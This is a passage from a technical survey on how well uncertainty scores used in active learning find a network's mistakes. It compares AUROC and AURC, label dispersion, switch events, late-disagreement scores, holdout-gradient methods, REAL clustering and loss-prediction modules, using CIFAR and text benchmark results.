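All of these measures average over the whole pool, so they are of little use for judging a small batch. Suppose two scores rank the pool with 2,000 mistakes and 8,000 correct predictions. Score X places 1,000 of the mistakes at the top and orders the other 9,000 images at random. Score Y places 4,000 of the correct predictions at the bottom and orders the other 6,000 images at random.

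| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the top 1,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| Normalized AURC (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.32 |

For a batch of 1,000, score X finds three times as many mistakes as score Y. Yet the two have equal AUROC, and Y has the better AURC, whether normalized or not. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, at equal accuracy, one score's ROC curve is better everywhere exactly when its risk-coverage curve is, so such conflicts can occur only when the curves cross, as those of X and Y do. Crossings also occur with real scores. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes an experiment with Monte Carlo dropout in which a favourable area under the curve hides a worse result at one coverage level.

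AURC favours Y because each mistake raises the risk at every coverage that includes it, so the most confident mistakes have the most weight. By the formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a mistake on the most confident of 10,000 images has a weight of 9.79, compared with 0.105 at the edge of the 1,000 least confident images and 0.0001 on the least confident image. The part of the ranking that active learning uses therefore hardly affects AURC, while a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

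In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that, on the CIFAR-10 test set, AURC favoured the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout over the score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain, although the Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and ranked its mistakes better. A handful of confident mistakes caused this. They propose a different area measure that divides the number of accepted mistakes by the size of the whole pool instead of the accepted part. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so it would give scores X and Y the same value, 0.06, and is no more useful for choosing a batch of 1,000.

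Gogulapati's combined score also shows, on a real network, that summary metrics can differ from results at a given batch size. Its AUROC is 0.881, against 0.923 for least confidence, and its normalized AURC is 0.16, against 0.09. Yet at 1,000 images it finds 422 mistakes, and least confidence finds 425. At 2,000 images it finds 73 fewer than least confidence. A study of active learning should therefore report the number of mistakes found at the batch sizes it uses, with AUROC and AURC as a supplement at most.

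### What can distort the result

The most common distortion comes from comparing networks of different accuracy. Ding and colleagues took a 100-layer network with 95.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and imagined copies of it in which the least confident correct predictions become mistakes. With 300 added mistakes, accuracy falls to 92.30%, but AUROC rises from 0.937 to 0.981. The selection error rate has the same problem. The original network makes 470 mistakes, so a batch of its 1,000 least confident predictions contains at least 530 correct ones, and all 300 added mistakes fall in that batch. This raises the selection error rate by 30 points, although the images and the scores are the same. Lift rises too, unless the original batch already contained every mistake.

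*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC against this example, arguing that the damaged network's scores do separate its mistakes better and that real networks don't behave like the imagined ones. Across 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03. That is good evidence that AUROC doesn't systematically reward bad classifiers. It doesn't make the AUROCs of any two particular networks comparable, because, as *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out, each network misclassifies different images, so its scores are tested on a different classification problem.

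The area under the precision-recall curve is even more sensitive to the network's error rate. In error detection, precision is the selection error rate, and *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that this area can grow either because the score improves or because the network gets worse. Comparing scores on one frozen network avoids this problem. Where that is impossible, a study should at least report the pool's error rate and the raw counts, so that readers can calculate lift, recall and the distance to the error oracle.

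A related problem arises when the score comes from a different network than the one whose mistakes the experimenter counts. Ding and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles change the predictions as well as the uncertainty estimates. For example, an ensemble's averaged prediction can be correct on an image that one of its members misclassifies. Measuring BALD against the ensemble's mistakes and least confidence against a single network's mistakes would mix the quality of the scores with the quality of the predictors. One should instead test every score against the same predicted labels. For an ensemble, this means computing least confidence from the averaged prediction and comparing it with BALD on that prediction's mistakes.

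The selection error rate can also vary from one training run to another. Gogulapati trained one network, and the bootstrap intervals in that work cover only the choice of test images. Another random start or labelled set could change which images the network gets wrong. Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt warn that active-learning results depend heavily on the examples a run starts with, and they repeat each experiment ten times. Repeating the check in this way would mean training several networks on different random labelled sets and reporting the average and spread of their selection error rates.

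Merging all the networks' predictions into one list is not a substitute for measuring each network separately. If one network is generally less confident than another, most of the top 1,000 in the merged list would come from it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that the AURC of such a list can differ appreciably from the average over the separate models.

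Some experiments score only a random part of the pool, to save computation or to avoid choosing near-duplicates. A batch of 1,000 is then a larger share of the images scored, so its error rate can differ even though the score is the same. In Gogulapati's test set, the top 1,000 of 10,000 images by least confidence have a selection error rate of 42.5%. If one first drew 2,000 images at random and then took the top 1,000 of those, the batch would be the more uncertain half of the sample, and its error rate would be about 14%, the rate for the top 5,000 of the full set. Studies should therefore state how many images they scored and compare batches that make up the same share of that number.

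A batch can have lift just because it contains more images from hard classes. Gogulapati's network correctly classifies 97.1% of automobiles but only 83.7% of cats, which it most often mistakes for dogs. Selecting all 1,000 cats in the test set would find 163 mistakes, a lift of 2.3, without distinguishing between individual cats. Part of a score's lift may likewise come from ranking hard classes above easy ones.

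To measure how much of the lift comes from the class mix, one can compare the selected batch with a random batch that has the same number of images of each class. Suppose the top 1,000 images were 400 cats, 300 dogs and 300 automobiles. The network misclassifies 16.3% of cats, 10.4% of dogs and 2.9% of automobiles, so a random batch with this mix would contain about 105 mistakes, compared with 71 in an ordinary random batch. A selection error rate of 42.5% would then be 4.0 times the rate expected from the class mix, compared with an ordinary lift of 6.0.

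Finally, some of the recorded mistakes are errors in the labels. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous or wrongly labelled images among the most confident mistakes on CIFAR-10, and *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) reports the same for its own confident mistakes. The network usually gives a confident and correct answer for mislabelled images like the horse listed as a deer, so they land near the bottom of the ranking and the score seems to have missed real mistakes. Fifty such images at the very bottom of Gogulapati's pool of 708 mistakes would keep AUROC below about 0.93, even if the rest were ranked perfectly. The more accurate the network, the larger the share of its recorded mistakes that come from bad labels.

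At the top of the ranking, the problem is more often ambiguous images, such as the brown blur, where whether the network's answer counts as a mistake is nearly a matter of chance. On the CIFAR-10 test set, one can count mistakes once against the official labels and once against the most common human answers in CIFAR-10H, then check whether the scores rank in the same order both times.

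## Label dispersion: prediction changes during training as a sign of error

Least confidence, entropy and BALD all use a network that has finished training. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues distrusted such scores because trained networks often make mistakes with high confidence. They instead recorded the network's predicted label for each unlabelled image at every epoch of training, and gave high scores to images whose predicted label kept changing. They expected the network to misclassify these images.

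### Forgetting events

The idea came from research on labelled images. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted "forgetting events", in which a network classifies a training image correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. Checking every image after every update would take too much computation, so they checked an image only when it came up in a training batch, which makes their counts lower bounds.

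Images with no forgetting event after the network first learns them are called unforgettable. In CIFAR-10, 15,628 training images (31.3%) were unforgettable in all five training runs. In MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%. The number of forgetting events per image depends mostly on the image rather than on chance, since the counts from two runs with different random starts had an average correlation of 0.89.

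Toneva and colleagues then retrained the network on CIFAR-10 with some of the training images removed. Removing the 30% that the network had forgotten least left accuracy about the same, while removing images at random quickly lowered it. They also removed groups of 5,000 images at a time. Accuracy usually fell more when they removed groups that the network had forgotten more often, but this trend reversed among the most forgotten images. Some of those images seemed to do harm, possibly because their labels were wrong. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels, the most forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and no image with a changed label was unforgettable.

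Counting forgetting events requires the true label, which active learning doesn't have. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues therefore checked whether a prediction had changed instead of whether it had become wrong.

### The dispersion score

The label dispersion of an image is

dispersion = 1 − f / T

where T is the number of epochs and f is the number of epochs in which the network predicted the image's most frequent label. If a network predicts "cat" in 90 of 100 epochs, the dispersion is 0.10. This is the formula for the vote-based variation ratio, with one network's epochs in place of the members of a committee. Because there are 100 epochs instead of, say, five networks, the score is much finer and produces fewer ties. The early "members" are poor classifiers, however, and their votes count as much as the late ones.

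Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues illustrate the score with four images. The network correctly labels one a car, with a confidence of 0.99 and a dispersion of 0.01. It mislabels the other three with high confidence, but their dispersion is high because the predicted label kept changing over the last epochs. These hand-picked cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

Tracking the predicted labels takes a lot of computation. In the first round, the labelled set has 5,000 images and the pool has 45,000, so predicting the whole pool in each of 100 epochs takes 4.5 million predictions. Least confidence needs only 45,000, because it runs the network on the pool once. Training on the labelled images takes 500,000 single-image passes. A training pass also computes gradients, and if it takes about as much computation as three predictions, the tracking takes three times as much as the training.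 This ratio falls as the labelled set grows, and with 12,500 labelled images the two take about the same amount of computation.

### Mistakes among the selected images

To check the score, Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the initial labelled set, a random 10% of the training images, and measured its accuracy on each score's top-ranked images from the rest of the pool. They treated lower accuracy as a sign of more informative images, reasoning that the network learns little from the label of an image it already classifies correctly but can learn from a mistake.

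On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was less accurate on the images with the highest dispersion than on those chosen by any other practical method, regardless of how many images each method selected. Accuracy stayed nearly constant for random selection and was zero by definition for the error oracle. The paper plots these results but gives no accuracies in its text, so we can rank the methods but not calculate a lift.

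The ranking also leaves out the most relevant competitors, least confidence and entropy. Least confidence should find the most mistakes if a network's probabilities are right. The other practical methods in the study were BALD, margin, and three that select for variety or for images unlike the labelled ones. The check also covers only the first network, trained on 5,000 labels. Dispersion might have a smaller or larger advantage once the network is trained on more of the data.

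### Accuracy after labelling the selected images

The same study tested whether dispersion leads to better networks. In each of four rounds, the algorithm selected another 5% of the training images, until 30%, or 15,000 images, had labels. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch each time, for 100 epochs, and repeated the experiment three times. These are the average test accuracies at the end:

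| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 90.74% | 60.66% |
| BALD | 90.66% | 59.54% |
| Margin | 90.44% | 59.78% |
| K-center greedy | 89.57% | 59.64% |
| Core-set | 89.45% | 59.87% |
| VAAL | 87.88% | 58.42% |
| Random | 87.65% | 58.47% |
| All 50,000 labels | 93.61% | 74.61% |

K-center greedy and core-set choose images that together cover the pool well. VAAL trains a second network to recognise images unlike the labelled ones.

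The paper's text gives the fourth-round gain over random selection on CIFAR-10 as "around 7.5%", but the table shows a gain of 3.1 percentage points, or 3.5% relative to random selection's accuracy. The 7.5% may be a share of labels that the researchers mistakenly described as a gain in accuracy, because the gain is described in the text as equivalent to annotating 4,000 fewer images, which is 8% of the training set. On CIFAR-100, the gain is 2.2 points.

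Dispersion beats BALD on CIFAR-10 by 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images. The table has no standard deviations, and three runs are too few to establish such a small difference. On CIFAR-100, dispersion beats core-set, the next best method, by a larger 0.8 points. All methods and runs apparently started from the same randomly chosen labelled set, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results depend on that choice.

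The dispersion study also lists the error oracle among the methods it evaluates. The oracle selects only misclassified images, so the accuracy of networks trained on its selections would directly test the idea that mistakes are the most informative images. But the table has no row for the oracle, and the text doesn't report that accuracy.

### Images with the same dispersion can have very different histories

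Dispersion counts the labels but ignores their order. Suppose a network trains for 100 epochs and ends by predicting "cat" for three images:

- Image 1 is "dog" for 40 epochs and then "cat" for 60.
- Image 2 repeats the sequence cat, dog, cat, dog, cat 20 times, which also gives 60 epochs of "cat" and 40 of "dog".
- Image 3 is "dog" for 95 epochs and then "cat" for the last five.

| Measure | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
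|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Number of switches | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| Last epoch with a label other than "cat" | 40 | 99 | 95 |

Images 1 and 2 have the same dispersion, although the prediction for image 1 settled long before training ended and the prediction for image 2 never settled. Counting switches, the changes of label from one epoch to the next, separates them clearly. But image 3 has as many switches as image 1, even though its label changed just before the end. Dispersion does worse on image 3, rating it the safest of the three, because it measures stability around the most frequent label, "dog", which the network no longer predicts.

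If late changes are a sign of error, a better score would compare the earlier predictions with the final one and give the most weight to late disagreements.

### Late disagreement and actual test errors

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, tested a score of this kind against real mistakes. They wanted to decide which predictions a network should withhold, so their results are also evidence about selection error rates. They trained VGG16, a 16-layer network, on the full CIFAR-10 training set for 300 epochs, saved a copy after every 50 batches, and ran the copies on the test images.

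For each image, they found the copies whose predicted label differed from the final one. They gave each of these disagreements a weight

v_t = 1 − t^0.05

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, so the weight falls from 1 to 0. The score is the average weight of the disagreements, and a low score means that they came late. With one saved copy per epoch, image 1 in the example would score 0.087, image 2 would score 0.046 and image 3 would score 0.049. The two images with late changes now stand apart from the settled one.

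The final network misclassified 6.07% of the test images, or 607 of 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues report its error rate on the predictions it keeps after rejecting various shares of the images. Subtracting those mistakes from the total gives the approximate number among the rejected images:

| Images rejected | Late disagreement | Least confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
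| 500 | 299 | 181 | 181 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 442 | 357 | 349 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 556 | 523 | 526 | 121 |
| 3,000 | 583 | 574 | 578 | 182 |

The advantage is largest in the small batches that active learning uses. Among the 500 images ranked most suspicious, 60% are mistakes with late disagreement and 36% with least confidence, which gives lifts of 9.9 and 6.0. All three scores start from the same overall error rate, and the results are averages over five runs with very small standard deviations. This comparison is much stronger evidence that training history helps to find mistakes than the curves in the dispersion study, because it includes least confidence and gives numbers. However, the networks were trained on 50,000 labels rather than the small labelled sets of early active learning, and Rabanser and colleagues tested a weighted score, not plain dispersion.

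The end of training seems to matter most on CIFAR-10. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the last tenth of the saved copies, the error rate on the 95% of predictions they kept rose from 3.24% to 3.39%, compared with 4.48% for least confidence. They also found that 25 to 50 copies spread over all of training work almost as well as hundreds. An active-learning experiment could therefore track the pool every second or fourth epoch and cut the computation for tracking by half or three quarters.

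They also tried a weighted count of switches, which did not reliably beat late disagreement. That isn't a fair test of counting switches, because it uses the same weights as before, which count early switches more than late ones. An unweighted count, or one that favours late switches, could do better.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Rejecting 30% of the images lowers the network's error rate from 24.2% to 14.1% with late disagreement, but only to 20.7% with least confidence. That would mean the images rejected by least confidence contain only 40% of the mistakes, when random selection would find about 30%. Least confidence works far better on CIFAR-10, so the large gap between the two scores on ImageNet may reflect a weak baseline.

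A predicted label can also be unstable because the image is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which presents a later version of the method, links unstable predictions to aleatoric uncertainty, such as overlap between two classes. The cause doesn't matter when deciding which predictions to withhold, but an annotator's label for a blurred image of a cat or dog may teach the network little. For labelled data, *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* reports that the number of times a prediction flips during training doesn't distinguish rare images from mislabelled ones or from members of a complex group.

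### Switch events as an acquisition score

Two later active-learning methods count switches directly. *Forgetful Active Learning With Switch Events* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) selects the pool images whose predicted label changed most often between consecutive epochs. Every forgetting event involves a switch, but many switches are not forgetting events, such as a change from "dog" to "frog" on an image of a cat, where both predictions are wrong.

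The researchers started with 128 labelled images and added 1,024 in each round. They compared methods by the area between each method's accuracy curve and that of random selection over the first 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this area was 21.8 for switch events, 9.9 for least confidence and 0.5 for entropy. With a DenseNet-121, it was 15.5 for switch events, while least confidence did worse than random selection. The images selected by switch events were therefore useful for training, but the researchers didn't measure how many of them the network had misclassified, so the results don't establish that switches predict mistakes.

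Benkert, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2023) came closer to checking this in *Gaussian Switch Sampling*. They first trained a network on all the labelled CIFAR-10 training images and counted the switches for each image. They then trained a second network, starting with 128 labelled images and adding more in order from the most switches to the fewest. This order gave worse results than random selection or any of the other scores they tested in the same way.

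They concluded that switches identify the most informative images, which are often outliers that a network can't use while it has few labels. But poor training results alone can't show that the images were informative, because the results would also be poor if the images with the most switches were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Their second test used true labels. For each batch-selection method, they looked at how often a network trained on the full data had forgotten the images in the resulting training set. They compared the distribution of these counts with that of a training set chosen using the forgetting counts. Switch events gave the closest match, ahead of entropy and least confidence.

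However, the test used forgetting events as a stand-in for mistakes, and an image can have one without the other. The network may forget an image ten times and still end up classifying it correctly, while an image it never learns is always misclassified but has no forgetting events. The test also compared whole distributions, so two methods could match closely while selecting different images.

Gaussian switch sampling fits two bell curves to the switch counts to split the pool into a group with few switches and a group with many. It draws each batch at random from the group with many, to avoid filling the batch with outliers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on 9,344 labels chosen this way reached 66.11% accuracy, compared with 65.47% for least confidence and 65.02% for random selection. With 1,152 labels, it reached 42.00%, slightly below the 42.48% for random selection.

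### Predicting the training history instead of recording it

Kye, Choi and colleagues (2022) consider it impractical to run the network on a large pool of unlabelled images after every epoch, so in *TiDAL* they add a small module to the network that learns to predict the training history. This history is the average of the softmax probabilities over all epochs so far, just as Monte Carlo dropout averages them over its passes. The module learns from the labelled images, whose probabilities are already computed during training. After training, it predicts the average for each unlabelled image, and the algorithm computes entropy or margin from that prediction.

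Like dispersion, the average ignores the order of the epochs. If the network had put 100% on its predicted label each time, images 1 and 2 above would both average 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", with an entropy of 0.673. But the average also reflects how close each prediction was, which dispersion ignores. An image that stays at 51% "cat" in every epoch has a dispersion of 0 but a high entropy.

Kye and colleagues argued that a network's prediction history reveals uncertainty better than its final prediction does. To support this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the images from five classes, and they merged the classes into a common group and a rare one. Scores from the probabilities averaged over training separated the two groups, but scores from the final probabilities did not. The researchers had no direct measure of each image's difficulty, so they used the rarity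 of its class instead. Because many images from common classes are hard and some from rare classes are easy, the experiment doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes either score would find.

They also prove that easy examples converge faster than hard ones, but they define an easy example as one that other examples of its class influence more strongly during training. The proof supports the general idea but doesn't show that slow convergence predicts a wrong answer on a new image.

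On the CIFAR-10 test set, the output of TiDAL's module was closer to the true average probabilities than the network's final prediction was. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selecting images with the module led to higher accuracy than selecting them by the entropy or margin of the final probabilities, except for an early stretch on CIFAR-100 when margin was ahead. These results support the method as a way to choose images for labelling, but they don't include a count of mistakes among the selected images.

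Kye and colleagues acknowledge that TiDAL can miss images that the network misclassifies with high confidence during training. Dispersion and switch counts have the same weakness. If a network labels an image of an ostrich "deer" in every epoch, the image's dispersion, switch count and number of disagreements with the final label are all zero. Rabanser and colleagues also mention that an image's label can converge early to the wrong class.

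## Methods that try to pick out wrong predictions directly

Detecting a mistake like the ostrich that a network always labels "deer" requires evidence beyond the network's predictions for that image. Researchers have looked for this evidence in labelled images kept out of training, in the predictions for similar examples, and in a second model that learns where the first one fails.

### Trying out a prediction on a holdout set

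Because a model can be uncertain and still right, Aljundi, Chumerin and Olmeda Reino (2022), in *Identifying Wrongly Predicted Samples*, look for mistakes without relying on uncertainty alone. Their method acts as if a prediction were right and checks whether that does any damage. It needs a holdout set, a small collection of labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image in the pool, the program goes through these steps:

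1. Take the label that the network predicts and treat it as the true one.
2. Starting from the current weights, take a few training steps on this one image with that label.
3. Measure how much the loss on the holdout set has changed.
4. Go back to the original weights before trying the next image.

The score is the change in loss,

S(x) = L_v(θ_x) − L_v(θ)

where θ stands for the current weights, θ_x for the weights after the steps on image x, and L_v for the total loss on the holdout set. The annotator receives the images with the highest scores. The idea is that training on a correct label should help with other images, while training on a wrong one moves the boundary between classes in the wrong direction. A few steps towards "deer" on a picture of an ostrich should make the network worse at recognising birds of that kind.

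Aljundi and colleagues take three steps per image and change only the network's last layer, which they found made no significant difference to the results. This greatly reduces the computation, because the rest of the network has to process each holdout image only once. Testing 45,000 pool images on a holdout set of 5,000 still means computing the last layer 225 million times.

### The fast version

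A cheaper score follows from a standard approximation. Let g_x be the gradient of the loss on pool image x with its predicted label, meaning the list of slopes that gives how fast the loss changes with each weight. Let g_v be the gradient of the holdout loss. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights to

θ_x = θ − η g_x

For a small step, the change in the holdout loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

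L_v(θ_x) ≈ L_v(θ) + g_v · (θ_x − θ) = L_v(θ) − η g_v · g_x

Subtracting L_v(θ) leaves −η g_v · g_x. The learning rate is the same for every image and doesn't affect the ranking, so the fast score drops it:

S_a(x) = −g_v · g_x

The program computes g_v once, and scoring the pool then costs about as much as running the network on it.

The holdout gradient is a sum over the holdout images, so the fast score compares x with each of them in turn. With two classes and a single trainable layer, the comparison between x and holdout image j is

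g_x · g_j = (p_x − ŷ_x)(p_j − y_j)(φ_x · φ_j)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to class 1, ŷ_x is the predicted label of x, and y_j is the true label of image j. Both labels are 0 or 1. The last factor measures how similar the two images are in the network's internal representation. If x resembles holdout images whose true label matches the predicted label of x, the products are positive and the score is negative. If x resembles holdout images with the other label, the score is positive. If x resembles none of them, the score is close to zero. Aljundi and colleagues therefore interpret the score as measuring dissimilarity to the holdout set, either in the label or in the features.

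This can raise the scores of confident mistakes. Suppose class 1 is deer, class 0 is bird, and the similarity is 1 for both pairs below. The pool contains an ostrich that the network calls a deer with 97% confidence, and the holdout set contains another ostrich with the same wrong prediction. This pair adds −(0.97 − 1)(0.97 − 0) = 0.029 to the pool ostrich's score. The pool also contains a half-hidden deer that the network calls a deer with 60% confidence, and the holdout set contains a similar deer with the same prediction. This pair adds −(0.60 − 1)(0.60 − 1) = −0.16 to the pool deer's score. Least confidence would rank the deer far above the ostrich, at 0.40 against 0.03, and comparing with the holdout set reverses that order. But every product for the ostrich contains the small factor −0.03. Without a similar bird in the holdout set, its score stays near zero, so it is hard to distinguish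 from the many images that the network classifies correctly with 97% confidence.

### More mistakes found on MNIST, but similar accuracy

To count mistakes, Aljundi and colleagues trained a small network on 50 MNIST digits and added 50 more at each step. These are the shares of the selected images that the network had misclassified:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 72.2% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
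| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.4% | 62.2% | 60.6% |
| Full method | 90.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Fast version | 91.8% | 67.2% | 62.0% |

The full method leads BALD and dropout by 9 to 20 points throughout. The fast version is as good as the full method at step 1, but by step 10 it leads dropout by only 1.4 points. If the rates are averages over ten runs, like the paper's other results, each one comes from 500 images and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 1.4-point lead could be chance.

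Step 1 gives the fairest comparison because after that step each method's network has trained on different images. The paper doesn't give the pool's error rate, so the exact lift is unknown. In a separate experiment that also starts from 50 MNIST labels, the networks are roughly 60% to 78% accurate, which suggests that a random batch would contain roughly 22% to 40% mistakes. The table also leaves out least-confidence and entropy scores from a single network. In the 2021 preprint, Aljundi and colleagues report the same pattern on other datasets but give figures only for MNIST.

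The extra mistakes did not improve accuracy on ordinary balanced data. Aljundi and colleagues tested MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, with ten runs each. Both versions of their method did about as well as BALD, dropout and BADGE, which selects varied images with large gradients. Most methods beat random selection by only 2 to 3 points. On MNIST, the accuracy runs added 5 images per step, while the mistake counts came from runs that added 50.

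The gains came when some classes were rare. Aljundi and colleagues cut half of the classes to a tenth of the size of the others, in both the pool and the starting set. On MNIST, the full method then needed 5 steps to reach the accuracy that random selection reached after 10, and it was also the best method on KMNIST and SVHN. They credit its ability to find the rare classes, where most mistakes occur. The holdout set may also have helped. It was balanced, so a rare class counted as much as a common one in the full method's score, while BALD, dropout and BADGE selected images without this information.

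On CIFAR-10, all methods performed about equally, whether the classes were balanced or not. Aljundi and colleagues suggest that images of the same class differ so much that no single one has much influence. Their networks were also weak, reaching about 66% accuracy with 10,000 labels on balanced data, while a ResNet-18 in another study reached 87.6% with the same number of randomly chosen labels. These runs are therefore weak evidence of whether the method would help a well-trained CIFAR-10 network.

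### Minority predictions within a cluster

REAL, the text-selection method of Chen and colleagues, relies on the assumption that texts with similar internal representations usually share a label, so when the network's predictions within a group of such texts differ, the minority predictions are probably wrong. The method doesn't need a holdout set.

In each round, the program sorts the texts in the pool into K clusters by their representations in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The most common predicted label in a cluster becomes the cluster's label, and every text with a different prediction counts as a "pseudo error". In preliminary experiments, the cluster labels were right more than 80% of the time on every dataset.

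The program then divides the batch among the clusters in proportion to the total weight of their pseudo errors. A pseudo error's weight is one minus the probability that the network gives to its cluster's label. For example, suppose one cluster has three pseudo errors, for which the network gives the cluster's label probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. Their weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 2.4. If a second cluster has two pseudo errors at 40% each, its total is 1.2, so a batch of three would take two texts from the first cluster and one from the second. Within a cluster, the program picks pseudo errors at random. If the pseudo errors run out, it fills the batch with the texts that have the highest weights in the rest of the pool.

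Chen and colleagues call this sum the cluster's "error density", although they don't divide it by the number of texts in the cluster. A large cluster can therefore get a large share of the batch even if its predictions rarely disagree.

They compared REAL with eight other methods on five datasets, which cover film-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AGNEWS), medical abstracts (PUBMED), user requests (SNIPS) and questions (STOV). The table shows the results for REAL and entropy, averaged over eight rounds and four runs. The first-step loss is the average loss on the new batch when the network begins to train on it.

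| Dataset | Method | Selection error rate | Pool error rate | Lift | First-step loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Entropy | 49.6% | 11.9% | 4.15 | 0.70 | 91.95% |
| | REAL | 47.4% | 12.1% | 3.91 | 0.99 | 92.41% |
| AGNEWS | Entropy | 60.9% | 10.1% | 6.04 | 1.25 | 90.34% |
| | REAL | 55.4% | 9.6% | 5.77 | 1.36 | 91.08% |
| PUBMED | Entropy | 67.0% | 19.4% | 3.45 | 1.51 | 80.99% |
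| | REAL | 60.5% | 18.6% | 3.25 | 1.70 | 82.17% |
| SNIPS | Entropy | 41.1% | 2.7% | 15.32 | 1.02 | 95.99% |
| | REAL | 40.0% | 2.3% | 17.29 | 0.94 | 96.63% |
| STOV | Entropy | 73.3% | 10.5% | 6.99 | 2.14 | 86.56% |
| | REAL | 71.6% | 10.5% | 6.85 | 2.11 | 87.37% |

Entropy's batches contain more mistakes than REAL's on all five datasets, and its lift is higher on all but SNIPS. REAL still has higher accuracy on every dataset, so its advantage can't come from finding more mistakes. It beats the best competitor on each dataset by 0.43 to 0.70 points.

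SST-2 has two classes, so entropy selects the reviews with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. The loss on such a review is about ln 2, or 0.69, whichever label is correct, and entropy's average first-step loss is 0.70. REAL's first-step batches have a slightly lower error rate but a loss of 0.99, so some of their mistakes must be confident ones. Chen and colleagues state that REAL has the largest first-step loss on four of the datasets, but in their table this is true only for AGNEWS and PUBMED.

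They also checked whether REAL's selections fall where the network makes mistakes. They projected the texts onto a plane, divided it into a 50-by-50 grid and kept the 15% of cells whose true labels were most mixed, as a rough map of the boundaries between classes. On AGNEWS and PUBMED, the two largest datasets, REAL's selections matched the distribution of mistakes in these cells better than those of any other method tested.

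Spreading the batch over clusters seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues ranked the whole pool by weight instead, the method did about as well on PUBMED as the strongest competitor. Giving each cluster an equal share of the batch did slightly worse than that competitor in later rounds. The number of clusters mattered less, and REAL stayed ahead on AGNEWS and PUBMED with anything from tens to hundreds of clusters.

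REAL fails when a cluster's most common prediction is wrong. Suppose a cluster consists of 20 ostriches, and the network labels 18 of them "deer" and two "bird". REAL would take "deer" as the cluster's label and treat the two correct predictions as errors. Any ostrich it sent to the annotator would therefore be one the network had classified correctly. If the network labels all 20 "deer", the cluster has no pseudo errors, and REAL selects no images from it.

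Good clusters also depend on good representations. Chen and colleagues suggest that REAL could work for images, but they tested only text, with a pretrained model. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on 1,000 labelled images has had much less data from which to learn which images are similar.

### Training a model to predict the loss

Another option is to learn to predict mistakes from labelled examples. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) adds a small module that predicts the network's loss on each image. In a ResNet-18, the module takes features from four depths and combines them into one number. The annotator receives the images with the highest predicted loss.

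Training the module to match the exact loss didn't work well, because losses shrink as the network learns and the module mostly followed that general decline. Yoo and Kweon therefore train it on pairs of images, and only the order counts. If image i has the larger true loss, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (l̂_i − l̂_j))

where l̂ is the predicted loss. For predictions of 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. It disappears once the prediction for i is at least 1 higher than the prediction for j.

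The module's "ranking accuracy" is the share of pairs of test images that it puts in the right order. This reached 90.74% on CIFAR-10 after the last round, and was about 70% for detecting objects in photographs and about 75% for locating body joints.

Few of the CIFAR-10 pairs test whether the module finds mistakes. The network was about 91% accurate, so it classified both images correctly in 83% of random pairs and got both wrong in another 1%. Only 16% of pairs contain one mistake and one correct prediction. The module could have reached its ranking accuracy of 90.74% by ordering anywhere from 43% to 100% of these mixed pairs correctly, and 43% would be worse than chance. Yoo and Kweon don't report the ranking accuracy of entropy on CIFAR-10 either.

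After 10,000 labels, the networks trained on the module's selections reached 91.01% accuracy, compared with 90.59% for entropy and 87.64% for random selection. Yoo and Kweon call the gain over entropy marginal and stress that the module also works for tasks other than classification. In locating body joints, the module's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the true loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy.

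The small lead over entropy disappeared in later tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rank for Active Learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five runs and got 90.45% for the module and 90.64% for entropy. The rank correlation between the module's predictions and the true test losses was 0.971, where 1 means a perfect order, so even a nearly perfect ranking of the losses gave no advantage over entropy. In gender classification on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the module reached 91.11% and entropy 92.25%.

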